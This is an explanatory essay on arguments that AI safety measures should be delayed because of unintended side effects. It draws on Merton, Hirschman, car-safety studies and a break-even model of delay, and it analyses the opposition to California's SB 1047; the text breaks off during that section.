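# Unintended consequences as a reason to delay AI safety measures

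## What an unintended-consequence argument claims

An AI safety measure is a law, rule, company policy or technical safeguard meant to reduce harm from artificial intelligence. Examples include an age check on a chatbot and a statute that makes developers publish their plans for preventing catastrophes. People who make an unintended-consequence argument against such a measure often accept its aim, but they predict that it would cause some other harm as an unintended side effect. They conclude that the authorities should postpone, narrow or drop it.

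The unintended-consequence argument is much older than AI. English critics of poor relief used it before 1834, American critics of car safety rules took it up in the 1970s, and it has also appeared in disputes over tobacco and climate. Sometimes the critics were right. But the argument depends on a forecast, and if it persuades people, the measure never takes effect and nobody finds out whether the side effect would have come.

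### Objections that resemble it

Some opponents of AI safety measures deny that AI is dangerous. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) quotes the view that AI risk "has no basis in reality, but is mere science fiction". Anyone who holds that view can oppose a measure without arguing that it has side effects, since a measure against an imaginary danger is a waste even if it harms no one.

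Others object to burdens that everyone foresees, such as hiring compliance staff and releasing products later. The US government called for "removing red tape and onerous regulation" in its 2025 AI Action Plan, a passage that *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) cites as part of a wider turn towards deregulation. Legislators know about these burdens and have judged them acceptable, and the objectors dispute that judgment. A side effect comes from the way people respond to a rule, as when a firm withdraws a useful product or its users move to a less safe one. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because legislators can foresee a side effect once a witness has described it at a hearing, though they still do not intend it.

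Another objection is that the state has no right to act, for instance because publishing a model's code is a form of speech. Evidence about effects could not settle this claim of principle, which would stand even if the measure worked perfectly and hurt nobody.

In practice, advocates combine these claims. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who saw "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risks because regulation would obstruct progress that brings "extraordinary benefits". Critics of this kind usually add that the threat is remote. They have then estimated the danger and the benefits lost to regulation, but have not yet identified a side effect in the sense used here. It helps to assess each claim separately, because good evidence for one is not by itself evidence for the others.

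### The four parts

Spelled out, an unintended-consequence argument has four parts:

1. The measure: what the text requires, and of whom.
2. The mechanism: how people or firms would respond to it so as to produce harm.
3. The side effect: who suffers the harm, and how badly, compared with a world without the measure.
4. The step from "there may be a side effect" to "therefore wait".

*Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) gives an example of the first three. According to the paper, no provider could meet the standard that Article 4 of China's interim measures on generative AI set for chatbots' output. Providers who cannot guarantee a correct answer make their chatbots decline to give one, so the public loses answers it could have used. The paper borrows the economist Harold Demsetz's term "free lunch" fallacy for proposing a remedy while overlooking the harm the remedy itself does.

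Even if all of this is correct, it does not follow that China should have waited. The regulators could have required reasonable efforts at accuracy rather than accuracy itself, or tried the strict standard on a few providers for six months and counted the refusals. They could even have made the rule stronger by adding a penalty for needless refusals. Each of these options addresses the same worry, but an argument for delay recommends a different one, doing nothing for now. The paper itself makes a milder recommendation, that the proposer weigh the costs and compare other ways of reaching the same objective. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) warns that rules aimed at a particular technology can catch benign uses and open loopholes. It similarly recommends limiting the scope of such rules and using them only where a technology-neutral rule is impossible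 or impractical.

The fourth part therefore needs its own support. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* quotes critics who say that regulation should be "postponed to a time when regulators would enjoy greater knowledge". This is a real reason to wait, but it assumes that regulators will gain the knowledge without regulation. They will gain some of it, since researchers learn more about AI systems every month, but much of what there is to know about how firms respond to a rule can be learned only by having the rule, at least on trial. A case for waiting must also show that legislators could not repair the damage soon after passing the measure, and that the side effect is probable enough to outweigh the harm done during the delay.

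### Why measures misfire

The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the standard account of how well-meant action goes wrong in "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action" (1936). Merton named five causes. People act in ignorance because the relevant knowledge is missing or too hard to obtain. They make errors, typically by assuming that what worked before will work again. They can want an immediate result so much that they ignore later effects, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". They may act on basic values that rule out considering consequences at all. Finally, a public prediction can change the behaviour it describes and so fail to come true. Merton's example was Marx's forecast of ever more concentrated wealth, which encouraged workers to organise and so slowed the process.

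Merton did not equate unforeseen consequences with bad ones, and nothing in his list favours a measure's opponents over its drafters. A critic who predicts a side effect is limited by the same ignorance as the legislator. Self-defeating predictions also make it hard to judge afterwards how accurate critics were. If a warning leads legislators to fix the bill and the harm never occurs, the forecast looks false even though the warning was useful.

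Where Merton classified causes, the economist Albert O. Hirschman classified arguments. Hirschman (1988), in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, went through two centuries of opposition to civil rights, the wider franchise and the welfare state. He observed that opponents who face a popular aim tend to endorse it, "sincerely or otherwise", and to attack the means. He found three recurrent claims:

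- Perversity: the measure worsens the problem it addresses. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) proposes, for example, that more AI regulation may leave organisations with less control.
- Futility: the measure changes nothing. William Dally, a senior vice-president of the chip maker Nvidia, told a US Senate hearing that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", in testimony that *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses.
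- Jeopardy: the measure endangers something else of value. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes, in order to attack it, the claim that oversight sacrifices speed which matters more to national security than any risk it removes.

In Hirschman's strict sense, jeopardy meant danger to an earlier reform, and he thought this version persuasive because it compares two goods of the same kind. The national security claim lacks that advantage because it requires comparing speed with safety, which have no common unit. The perversity and futility claims contradict each other, since a rule cannot both make things worse and have no effect. Hirschman noted that different critics generally make them, but when a single witness makes both about the same provision, at least one is wrong.

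Hirschman also doubted that perverse effects are nearly as common as people claim. He argued that a side effect usually reduces the benefit but "some positive margin survives". He had once checked a notorious case, a 1936 Colombian land law meant to turn tenants into owners. Most local accounts held that it had only led landowners to evict the tenants. Hirschman concluded from the historical record that the commentators had defamed the law and that it had a variety of useful results.

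Hirschman did not measure how often policies backfire. He chose his cases, and he mostly declined to dispute the substance of the arguments he collected. His main reason for optimism is that policy-making corrects perverse tendencies to the extent that it is repetitive and incremental, because each decision can then draw on experience with earlier ones. That reason does not apply when legislators pass a law once and leave it alone.

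One of his historical cases bears directly on the choice between redesign and delay. Critics of the English Poor Laws had long said that relief encouraged idleness and so produced poverty. In 1834 Parliament redesigned the system to avoid this effect, making the workhouse the only form of relief, under conditions harsh enough to deter applicants. Within a few years Disraeli and Dickens were attacking the new system, and people came to see side effects in it that were worse than the idleness it was supposed to cure.

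*Reactionary rhetoric reconsidered* objects that Hirschman's three claims characterise conservatism in general, and that reactionaries make different ones. Whether the claims are called conservative or reactionary matters little for AI policy. Hirschman himself conceded that any group out of power will use perversity and futility arguments, so an argument's form is poor evidence of the speaker's motives and no evidence of whether the argument is true.

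### The reformers' version

Hirschman was nearly as critical of his own side. In an essay for The American Prospect, he advised reformers to show restraint in using certain arguments, however persuasive. One is that a desperate predicament makes immediate action imperative whatever the consequences, which avoids discussing the perversity claim at all. His book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991) describes two more. The belief that all good reforms reinforce one another dismisses the jeopardy claim, and the belief that history is on the reformer's side dismisses the futility claim.

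The imminent-danger argument is easy to apply to AI policy, where some advocates of regulation expect catastrophe within years. They may be right about the danger, but it would not follow that every measure against it does more good than harm. The appeal to history now comes partly from the other side. In the Senate hearings, the witnesses who treated the development of AI as unavoidable were mainly from industry, and they used that claim both to promote the technology and to call its regulation futile.

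Hirschman's *The Rhetoric of Reaction* includes an imaginary dialogue in which one speaker predicts that acting will lead to disaster and the other answers with the dangers of not acting. Neither offers evidence. Hirschman advised examining the risks on both sides, guarding against them as far as possible, and remembering that the worst is not certain to happen.

### Car safety rules: a forecast that researchers could test

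In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required car makers to install safety features including seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windshields, dual brakes and padded instrument panels (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would be 20 percent higher without them. The economist Sam Peltzman disputed this in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), arguing that drivers who are less likely to die in a crash have less reason to avoid one. From time-series data, he concluded that the rules had saved some car occupants, but that less careful driving had offset almost all of the benefit by causing more pedestrian deaths and more nonfatal accidents. The finding he put forward "most confidently" was that the rules had not affected the highway death rate (quoted in the Fraser Institute's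 *Regulation*, 2023).

*A Critical Analysis of Peltzman's "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation"* criticized Peltzman's use of aggregated death rates and poor proxy measures, and found that a corrected version of his model showed fewer deaths under regulation. Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, examined 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes and linked the standards to substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile. He also found somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, whereas Peltzman's account requires more. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found riskier driving, but the engineering benefit appeared to "swamp" it.

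Peltzman had studied rules about car equipment. Laws requiring people to wear seat belts came later, starting in the United States with New York in December 1984, and they allowed a cleaner test. A driver's belt doesn't protect pedestrians or cyclists, so if belts make drivers careless, deaths in both groups should rise as belt use rises.

Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, ran this test on data from all the states from 1983 to 1997. People buckle up more when the roads are dangerous, so a plain correlation between belt use and deaths can make belts look harmful, a problem that had misled earlier researchers. Cohen and Einav avoided it by using only the changes in belt use that the laws produced. Deaths among occupants fell, and deaths among people outside cars showed no significant change. The government had expected that raising belt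 use from 68 to 90 percent would save 5,536 lives a year, but Cohen and Einav put the figure at roughly 1,500 to 3,000.

*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver solely for not wearing a belt were associated with 5 to 9 percent fewer occupant deaths. Weaker laws, under which police need another reason for the stop, had smaller effects that depended on the statistical model. Most estimates show no increase in deaths outside the car. A few do, mainly those that weight states by population, so the hypothesis that wearing a belt makes drivers less careful is not entirely ruled out.

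In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), Peltzman calls his 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" and says he was never against seat belts. He still holds that people offset some of the protection a rule gives them, and points out that his critics mostly accept this and argue about the size of the effect.

Drivers' behaviour probably did offset some of the benefit of seat-belt rules. An offset of a tenth would have been a reason to expect slightly less from the rules, and a complete offset would have been a reason to drop them. Reasoning about drivers' incentives could not show how large the offset was. The later evidence did not favour a weaker measure. Cohen and Einav found that laws with weaker enforcement raised belt use by about 11 percentage points, and laws with stronger enforcement by about 22.

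### The same argument about releasing AI systems

A company that releases an AI system also takes purposive action under uncertainty. It intends to help its customers, and critics may predict harm that it does not intend. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that the harms of AI often emerge late and indirectly, through feedback between systems, users, markets, institutions and the rules on AI. On this view, releasing AI and regulating it both intervene in a system that nobody fully understands.

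The same four parts apply to an argument against releasing a model, and the fourth is no easier to establish. The fact that a model may have harmful side effects is not enough to justify withholding it, because the developer could add safeguards or begin with a small group of users. Delay also harms people. Peltzman made this case about medicines in 1973, as Randall Kroszner recounts in Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences*. In 1962 the United States had begun to require official approval of claims that a new drug works, and Peltzman argued that the losses from the resulting delays exceeded any benefit by orders of magnitude.

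The same standard of proof for side effects has to apply to safety laws and to AI models. If a merely possible harm is enough reason to hold back a safety law, it is also enough to hold back most new AI models. People who want models held back for that reason also have to consider what harm a safety law might cause before supporting it.

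## How to weigh a predicted side effect against the cost of waiting

Suppose that a legislature can pass an AI safety measure now or a year from now. Opponents predict a side effect and ask for the year to study it. If the legislature acts now, the measure protects people during that year, but a real side effect will hurt people until someone corrects the law. The better choice depends on six quantities:

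- L: the harm the measure would prevent per year.
- T: the length of the delay, in years.
- p: the probability that the side effect is real.
- C: the yearly cost of the side effect, in the same unit as L.
- R: the repair time, meaning how many years the side effect lasts before legislators correct or repeal the measure.
- q: the probability that waiting would reveal a real side effect and let legislators remove it in advance.

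### The break-even probability

Waiting costs L × T, the harm that the measure would have prevented in the meantime. Acting now carries an expected side-effect cost of p × C × R. Waiting does not save all of that, because with probability 1 − q the legislature learns nothing useful and passes the same flawed measure later. The delay saves only the fraction q, so waiting is better only if

q × p × C × R > L × T.

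Dividing both sides by q × C × R gives the break-even probability, above which waiting wins:

p = (L × T) / (q × C × R).

Let L be 10, C be 40 and T be one year, so that the side effect, while it lasts, does four times as much harm as the measure prevents. The break-even probability is then:

| | Repair takes half a year | Repair takes three years |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting is certain to reveal and remove the side effect (q = 1) | 50% | 8% |
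| Waiting has a one-in-four chance of doing so (q = 0.25) | Waiting never wins | 33% |

In the "never" case, the formula gives a break-even probability of 200 percent, but no probability can exceed 100 percent. Repair time matters as much as severity, since halving either one doubles the break-even probability. An opponent who proves that a side effect would be severe has therefore established only one of the formula's terms.

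Supporters of a measure can make the opposite mistake of ruling out delay because the measure would do more good than harm every year, even with the side effect. Delay can still be worthwhile. Suppose C is only 5, half of L, and the side effect lasts ten years. If a year's study is certain to remove it, the break-even probability is 20 percent. Hirschman's observation that some net benefit usually remains is a good reply to people who want to drop a measure, but it does not answer people who want to postpone it.

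The hardest term to estimate is usually q, the chance that a delay will find and remove the problem. A request for delay that names no study, trial or expected event gives no reason to set q above zero. Longer delays need a higher q to justify them. Suppose p is 20 percent, C is 40 a year and repair takes three years. The expected harm from the side effect is then 24. If each year of waiting does 10 in harm, a one-year delay needs a q of at least 42 percent, and a two-year delay needs 83 percent. A three-year delay would do 30 in harm, so it could not be justified even if it were certain to remove the problem.

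Legislators also do not fully control the length of the delay, T. If a one-year postponement has a one-in-five chance of turning into ten years, the expected delay is 2.8 years, and the 8 percent in the table rises to 23 percent.

### Harm that outlasts the delay or the repair

The formula gives a harm next year the same weight as a harm in twenty years. Economists usually discount later harms, but this makes little difference over short periods. At 3 percent a year, discounting raises the break-even probability in the three-year example from 8.3 to 8.6 percent. If the side effect lasted thirty years, discounting would raise the break-even probability by half, from 0.8 to 1.2 percent.

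Rules that are hard to repeal have a long repair time, R, which strongly favours waiting, as the thirty-year case shows. Legislators can shorten R by drafting the measure to expire unless they renew it. If it expires after two years, R is at most two years, and the break-even probability in the example is at least 12.5 percent.

For irreversible harm, the total loss replaces C × R in the formula. The same applies to the cost of waiting if the harm during the delay is permanent. For example, a company that closed because of a badly drafted law may not reopen after the repeal, and a law that comes a year late does not bring back people who died in that year.

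Delay can also make the technology harder to control. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, wrote in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (reprinted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time people see the need, change has become slow and expensive. If a year's delay lets harmful practices become established, so that the later measure prevents a tenth less harm for the next ten years, the harm from waiting doubles from 10 to 20. The break-even probability then rises from 8 to 17 percent.

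The dilemma applies to rules as well as to technologies. Firms build departments, products and contracts around a rule, and some come to profit from it, so a rule with a bad side effect is easiest to change when it is new, before the side effect has appeared. Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. For a safety measure, this suggests acting early with a text that legislators can amend quickly.

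### What waiting would teach

Environmental economists have formalized the case for waiting. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a planner who can develop a piece of wilderness now or later and cannot undo the development. Suppose development earns 10 in the first period, and in the second has an 80 percent chance of earning 30 and a 20 percent chance of losing 40. Developing at once has an expected value of 10 + 24 − 8, or 26. Waiting until the uncertainty is gone, and then developing only in the good case, has an expected value of 24. Waiting avoids an expected loss of 8, a benefit economists call the quasi-option value, but forgoes the 10 from the first period, so the planner should develop at once. The 8 corresponds to q × p × C × R in the formula above, and the 10 to L × T.

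The value of waiting can thus be positive but too small to justify a delay. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, corrected a critic who had confused a positive value with a sufficient one, and quoted the 1974 paper to show that it had never treated irreversibility as a sufficient reason not to act. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that when the choice is all or nothing, the option value cannot exceed the value of the information. If we would learn nothing from a delay, it has no option value. The same reasoning can favour either side of a policy dispute, because both the costs and the benefits of a policy can be irreversible, as the OECD notes.

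Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives whether or not the planner goes ahead with development. Fisher and Hanemann contrasted this with cases in which only development produces the information. An oil company cannot know whether a structure off the California coast holds oil in commercial quantities until it drills a well, but biologists can study the medicinal properties of wild plants without anyone clearing the land. The case for taking at least some action is stronger when only action can produce the information. How much action is justified depends on how fast the information comes. If one exploratory well reveals nearly everything, there is no need to develop the whole field to find out.

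Economists have since had the same disagreement about AI. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy where each sector can adopt a faster-growing technology that may turn out to be disastrous, and where some adopters cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated probability of one. The best policy is therefore for sectors where a disaster would do little damage to adopt first, and for the others to follow as the risk appears smaller.

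In the numerical example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20 percent, and a coming disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the adopting sectors cannot switch back, and the yearly damage in a sector is one to five times its output when the technology arrives. Twenty years without a disaster would reduce the probability to about 8 percent. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8. Faster growth slows adoption because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities.

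The 60-year figure deserves little trust. The example discounts the future at 4 percent a year and assumes that the faster technology grows at 3.8 percent, so a permanent loss counts for 500 times its size in the first year. With the slower technology, the multiple is about 71. Acemoglu and Lensman themselves advise caution and add that faster adoption can become optimal if regulation prevents misuse.

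Their result about firms matters more for the timing of regulation. Firms that bear only part of the damage a technology causes adopt it too quickly, and some of that adoption is permanent, so a legislature that waits may be unable to undo it. A government can improve on this outcome by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough, while letting firms in other sectors decide whether to adopt it.

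Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objected to the assumption, which he calls "lab learning", that society learns about AI's harms at the same rate however little it uses AI. In his own model, people are more likely to discover a hidden harm the more they use the technology. Suppose a unit of use brings a benefit of 1 and may cause damage of 4, and the planner values the next period at 90 percent of this one. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below 25 percent. If use reveals the harm and society can then stop, that threshold rises to about 39 percent. (Gans's draft has a minus sign in the threshold formula where the payoffs in his proof require a plus; as printed, the formula would give 61 percent.) If adoption is irreversible, an optimistic planner should slow down, while a pessimistic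 one may still adopt a little to learn.

Both models are about adopting AI, but Gans's reasoning also applies to adopting a rule. He observes that laboratory tests can reveal only a technology's direct effects, not those that appear once people have adjusted their behaviour. Similarly, a legislature can test a filter's error rate before requiring the filter, but it can only guess how many users would move to a foreign service. If the rule is easy to repeal, that is a reason to adopt it, perhaps in one state or for one class of firms, rather than study it without adopting it.

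### Precaution on both sides

A measure that reduces one risk can increase another. John Graham and Jonathan Wiener's *Risk versus Risk* (1995) sorts these trade-offs into four types, by whether the new harm is the same kind as the old one and whether it falls on the same people. If a car safety rule leads to extra crashes that kill drivers, it does the same kind of harm to the same people. Peltzman claimed that such rules also led to more pedestrian deaths, which would transfer the risk to people the rules do not protect. An estimate of C has to include these people, who may have no representative at the hearing.

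The precautionary principle appears to offer a way to decide when nobody can estimate the probabilities. It began in environmental policy, and one common version holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that the principle is part of general international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI to guard against the risk of extinction. The paper acknowledges that lawyers still debate the principle's exact scope, and that most experts who warn of extinction do not claim it is likely.

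The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the precautionary principle in its strong form gives no guidance. It forbids whatever might cause serious harm, so it forbids both regulating and not regulating, since either might. In his view, people find the principle useful only because they notice some of the risks and overlook others.

An essay in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM made a similar case against precaution in AI policy. It claimed that slow approval of the ulcer drug misoprostol led to as many as 15,000 deaths in the early 1980s. It also cited a model from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, in which a 5 percent regulatory delay to driverless cars leads to 15,500 additional deaths. These figures come from advocates of light regulation, and the case for the cars rests on a forecast that they could cut road deaths by up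 to 90 percent. The reasoning, which Peltzman had already applied to medicines, is still sound, because the victims of a delay can't be named and are easy to leave out of the calculation. Delayed safety measures also have such victims, so anyone who counts the deaths from late drug approvals should also count those from late safety laws.

Philosophers have defended narrower versions of the precautionary principle. Stephen Gardiner's "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006) limited it to cases where nobody has reliable probabilities, one option could end in catastrophe, and the decision-maker cares comparatively little about what would be lost by choosing the safer option. Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) required consistency, meaning that a version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also count against that precaution because of its risks.

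These versions avoid Sunstein's objection, but they also justify fewer measures. They favour a duty to report dangerous incidents to a regulator, because a legislature can repeal the duty if it has bad side effects, whereas nobody can reverse a catastrophe that it might have helped to prevent. They give much less guidance on a measure that is itself hard to reverse, such as a permanent worldwide system for monitoring computers. They don't help with a choice between two moderate and repairable harms, for which the break-even formula is the better tool.

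### When a weak rule backfires

Economists can sometimes work out a rule's perverse effect in detail before anyone passes it. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) modelled two firms that build a product in sequence. A general-purpose developer creates an AI model and makes it safe to some degree. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use and can make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, the firms share the revenue, and each firm's cost of adding safety rises with the square of the amount it adds.

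In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety. If the firms split revenue equally and there is no regulation, each adds 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.5 and each firm earns a profit of 0.1875. If a regulator requires only the specialist to deliver a product with safety of at least 0.49, the developer stops spending on safety, because the specialist has to make up the difference or leave the market. The specialist then adds the whole 0.49, so the regulation makes the product slightly less safe. The specialist's profit falls to 0.005, while the developer's rises to 0.245.

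A rule is "weak" if it requires less safety than the market would have delivered without it. If the two firms split revenue equally, minimum levels below 0.375 change nothing, while levels between 0.375 and 0.5 reduce the product's safety to the legal minimum, a loss of up to a quarter. Laufer and colleagues proved that a range of minimums that reduce safety exists for every division of revenue in which both firms get a share, and that a minimum at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire.

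The remedy in the model is a stronger rule that covers both firms. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1.0, the product becomes twice as safe as it was without regulation, and each firm's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Both firms would have preferred this arrangement from the start, but they needed a law to make their promises to each other credible. Without one, the specialist would have earned more by cutting its own contribution once the developer had spent the money.

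The model is not based on data, and it makes some generous assumptions, namely that customers reward every improvement in safety, that the regulator can measure safety as a single number and enforce the minimum perfectly, and that no rival developer competes for the specialist's business. Laufer and colleagues found the same pattern in 49,686 simulated games in which firms chose both safety and performance, but the simulations share most of these assumptions. The model therefore shows that a side effect of this kind is possible but provides little evidence of how common it is. An opponent of a weak rule on specialists can cite a real mechanism, but that mechanism supports raising the minimum and extending it to developers, and a year's delay would do neither.

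### How far testimony should change the estimate

Legislators usually hear about side effects from people with a stake in the outcome. These people may well be right, but their objection is evidence only to the extent that they would have been less likely to object if the side effect were not real. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the side effect is real, given the testimony, are the odds before the testimony multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability that the witness would object if the side effect is real, divided by the probability that the witness would object if it is not.

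A side effect with a prior probability of 20 percent has odds of 1 to 4. A company that opposes the measure in any case might object with probability 0.95 if the side effect is real and 0.85 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so the objection raises the probability to about 22 percent. A researcher who supports the measure and has no reason to invent problems with it might report the side effect with probability 0.7 if it is real and 0.1 if it is not. That likelihood ratio is 7, so the report raises the probability from 20 percent to about 64 percent.

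In the case with a break-even probability of 33 percent, the company's objection should not change the decision, but the researcher's report should reverse it. If the company, which nearly always objects, does not mention the side effect, that is also evidence, and the probability falls from 20 to about 8 percent.

Ten independent objections like the company's would together raise the probability to about 43 percent, but ten companies repeating a briefing from their trade association provide little more evidence than one. A detailed claim that others can check, such as one that names the product a firm would withdraw and gives the cost figures, is stronger evidence because the firm risks being caught if it is false.

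All these probabilities are judgments, best based on a witness's record of earlier forecasts if someone has kept one. The same discount applies to a measure's supporters. If an advocacy group would call any AI law urgent, its claim that this one is urgent is weak evidence about L.

### Questions to put to each case

The formula and the theory behind it lead to six questions about any unintended-consequence argument:

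1. **Mechanism.** Who would change their behaviour, and how would that cause the harm? Without an answer, p has no basis beyond the witness's word.
2. **Precedent.** Has a similar rule had this effect elsewhere, and how long did the repair take? Real cases inform both p and R.
3. **Size.** How large is the harm compared with what the measure prevents, in the same unit and including people whom the measure does not protect?
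4. **Reversibility.** How soon could legislators correct the measure, and which harms on either side would be permanent?
5. **Learning.** What exactly would the delay reveal, by what date, and could researchers learn it just as well with the measure in force?
6. **Redesign.** Would a narrower, stronger or differently aimed measure avoid the side effect now?

If the measure can be redesigned to avoid the side effect, the alternative to waiting is the redesigned measure. Suppose the redesign removes the side effect but gives up a tenth of the protection. With L at 10, the redesign loses 1 a year, so ten years of using it would lose as much protection as one year without any measure.

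## California's frontier AI bill: the 2024 veto and the law that followed

In 2024 California nearly became the first American state with a law against catastrophic risks from AI. State Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 passed both houses in late August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Its best-known opponents mostly endorsed its aim but predicted that it would cause unintended harm. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener.

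### What SB 1047 required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to AI models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. It also applied to models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the operation thresholds but could not lower the dollar thresholds.

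Before training a model, the developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, write a safety plan and publish a redacted copy. The plan had to explain how the developer would test for "critical harm", such as a biological weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. The bill would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From January 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year.

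The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which opponents called a kill switch. This meant it could stop training the model and shut down every copy it controlled.

The bill let the attorney general sue developers who broke one of its duties, chiefly the duty to take "reasonable care", but it did not make them pay for every misuse of their models. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the computing cost of training, and 30 percent for a later violation. For a model with a computing cost of $100 million, that meant up to $10 million and then up to $30 million, on top of any damages.

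### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run and alter a copy. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote in a letter of 7 August that the bill might harm such models (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She expected that developers who were liable for other people's misuse would stop publishing their models, and that small firms would then lose systems they could never afford to train. She also thought that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off at any time. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li had made the same two points a day earlier in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (Li, 2024), where she predicted that the kill switch would "devastate" the open-source community.

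The forecast about the kill switch does not match the bill the legislature passed. The shutdown duty covered only copies "controlled by a developer", and a developer does not control a copy that somebody else has downloaded. Marcus made this point in *Dear Fei-Fei*, his reply to Li, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that Wiener cited the same limit. If customers use a model on the developer's own servers, the developer can already switch it off without any law. The forecast could still have come true in one narrow way, because companies that rent out very large computing clusters had to be able to shut down the machines of customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model.

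The forecast about liability had more to support it. The safety plan had to address changes that other people might make to the model, including removing its safeguards, and a company that publishes its model's parameters cannot prevent those changes. Eight members of Congress, including Lofgren, told Newsom that developers could not be expected to completely control what users do, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). Sunny Gandhi, vice-president of Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, answered in *Setting the Record Straight* by pointing out that responsibility passed to whoever spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a model, but removing a model's safeguards costs far less than that.

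The bill was also unclear on this point. It made developers responsible for "derivatives" of their models, but read literally, its definition of a fine-tuned derivative covers only copies that cost more than $10 million to fine-tune. That leaves out the cheap modifications that worried open-weight developers most. The omission was probably a drafting error, and it would not have fully protected these developers, because the ban on releasing a model that might "materially enable" a critical harm still applied to the original model.

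Withholding a model would be an unintended harm only if the model were safe. If cheap fine-tuning could make a model a real help to someone building a biological weapon, the bill was meant to keep it unpublished. Neither Lofgren nor Li estimated how many safe models cautious companies would hold back. There might have been none at first, since Meta's largest open-weight model that summer, Llama 3.1 405B, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, well below the bill's threshold.

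Lofgren did cite evidence about the danger, a July 2024 federal report that recommended monitoring open-weight models but not restricting them for the time being. But if those models were as safe as the report suggested, their developers would have had little trouble showing that they posed no unreasonable risk. The objection was therefore plausible for larger models in later years, when developers would have to judge what a court might call unreasonable.

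### Start-ups and universities

Li wrote that "budding coders and entrepreneurs" could not foresee every use of their models and that the bill would cripple academic research. The $100 million threshold largely addresses these objections. Li acknowledged that academic models fell below it, but argued that the bill would cover universities if governments funded them properly. Even then, it would have covered only universities that spent more than $100 million training a model, or more than $10 million fine-tuning one the bill already covered. Anthropic (2024), a developer the bill would have covered, told Newsom that the thresholds largely exempted smaller companies.

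Stanford law professor Mark Lemley noted in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that setting up compliance and monitoring is much harder for a start-up than for Google. That is true of most regulation, but few start-ups have nine-figure training budgets. The more serious risk to start-ups was indirect, because they might lose access to open-weight models if large companies stopped publishing them. This is the same harm Lofgren described, so an estimate of the bill's side effects should count it only once.

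After the legislature amended the bill in mid-August, Lofgren and another California Democrat, Anna Eshoo, gave a different reason to worry about small firms. They argued that if only a few large companies had to comply, those companies could influence the regulators and protect their own position (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). The bill contained some protection against this. It set up a nine-member board to approve the rules on which models the bill covered, reserved one seat for the open-source community, and barred members from having a financial interest in any company the board regulated. The worry was still reasonable, because large companies could have lobbied the board as they lobby most regulators. But the worry supports stricter safeguards on the board at least as well as it supports dropping the bill.

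### Companies leaving the state

Lofgren saw "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or keep their models out of California. She cited Meta's recent decision not to release an advanced model in Europe. OpenAI (2024) quoted her warning in its letter opposing the bill and added that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state.

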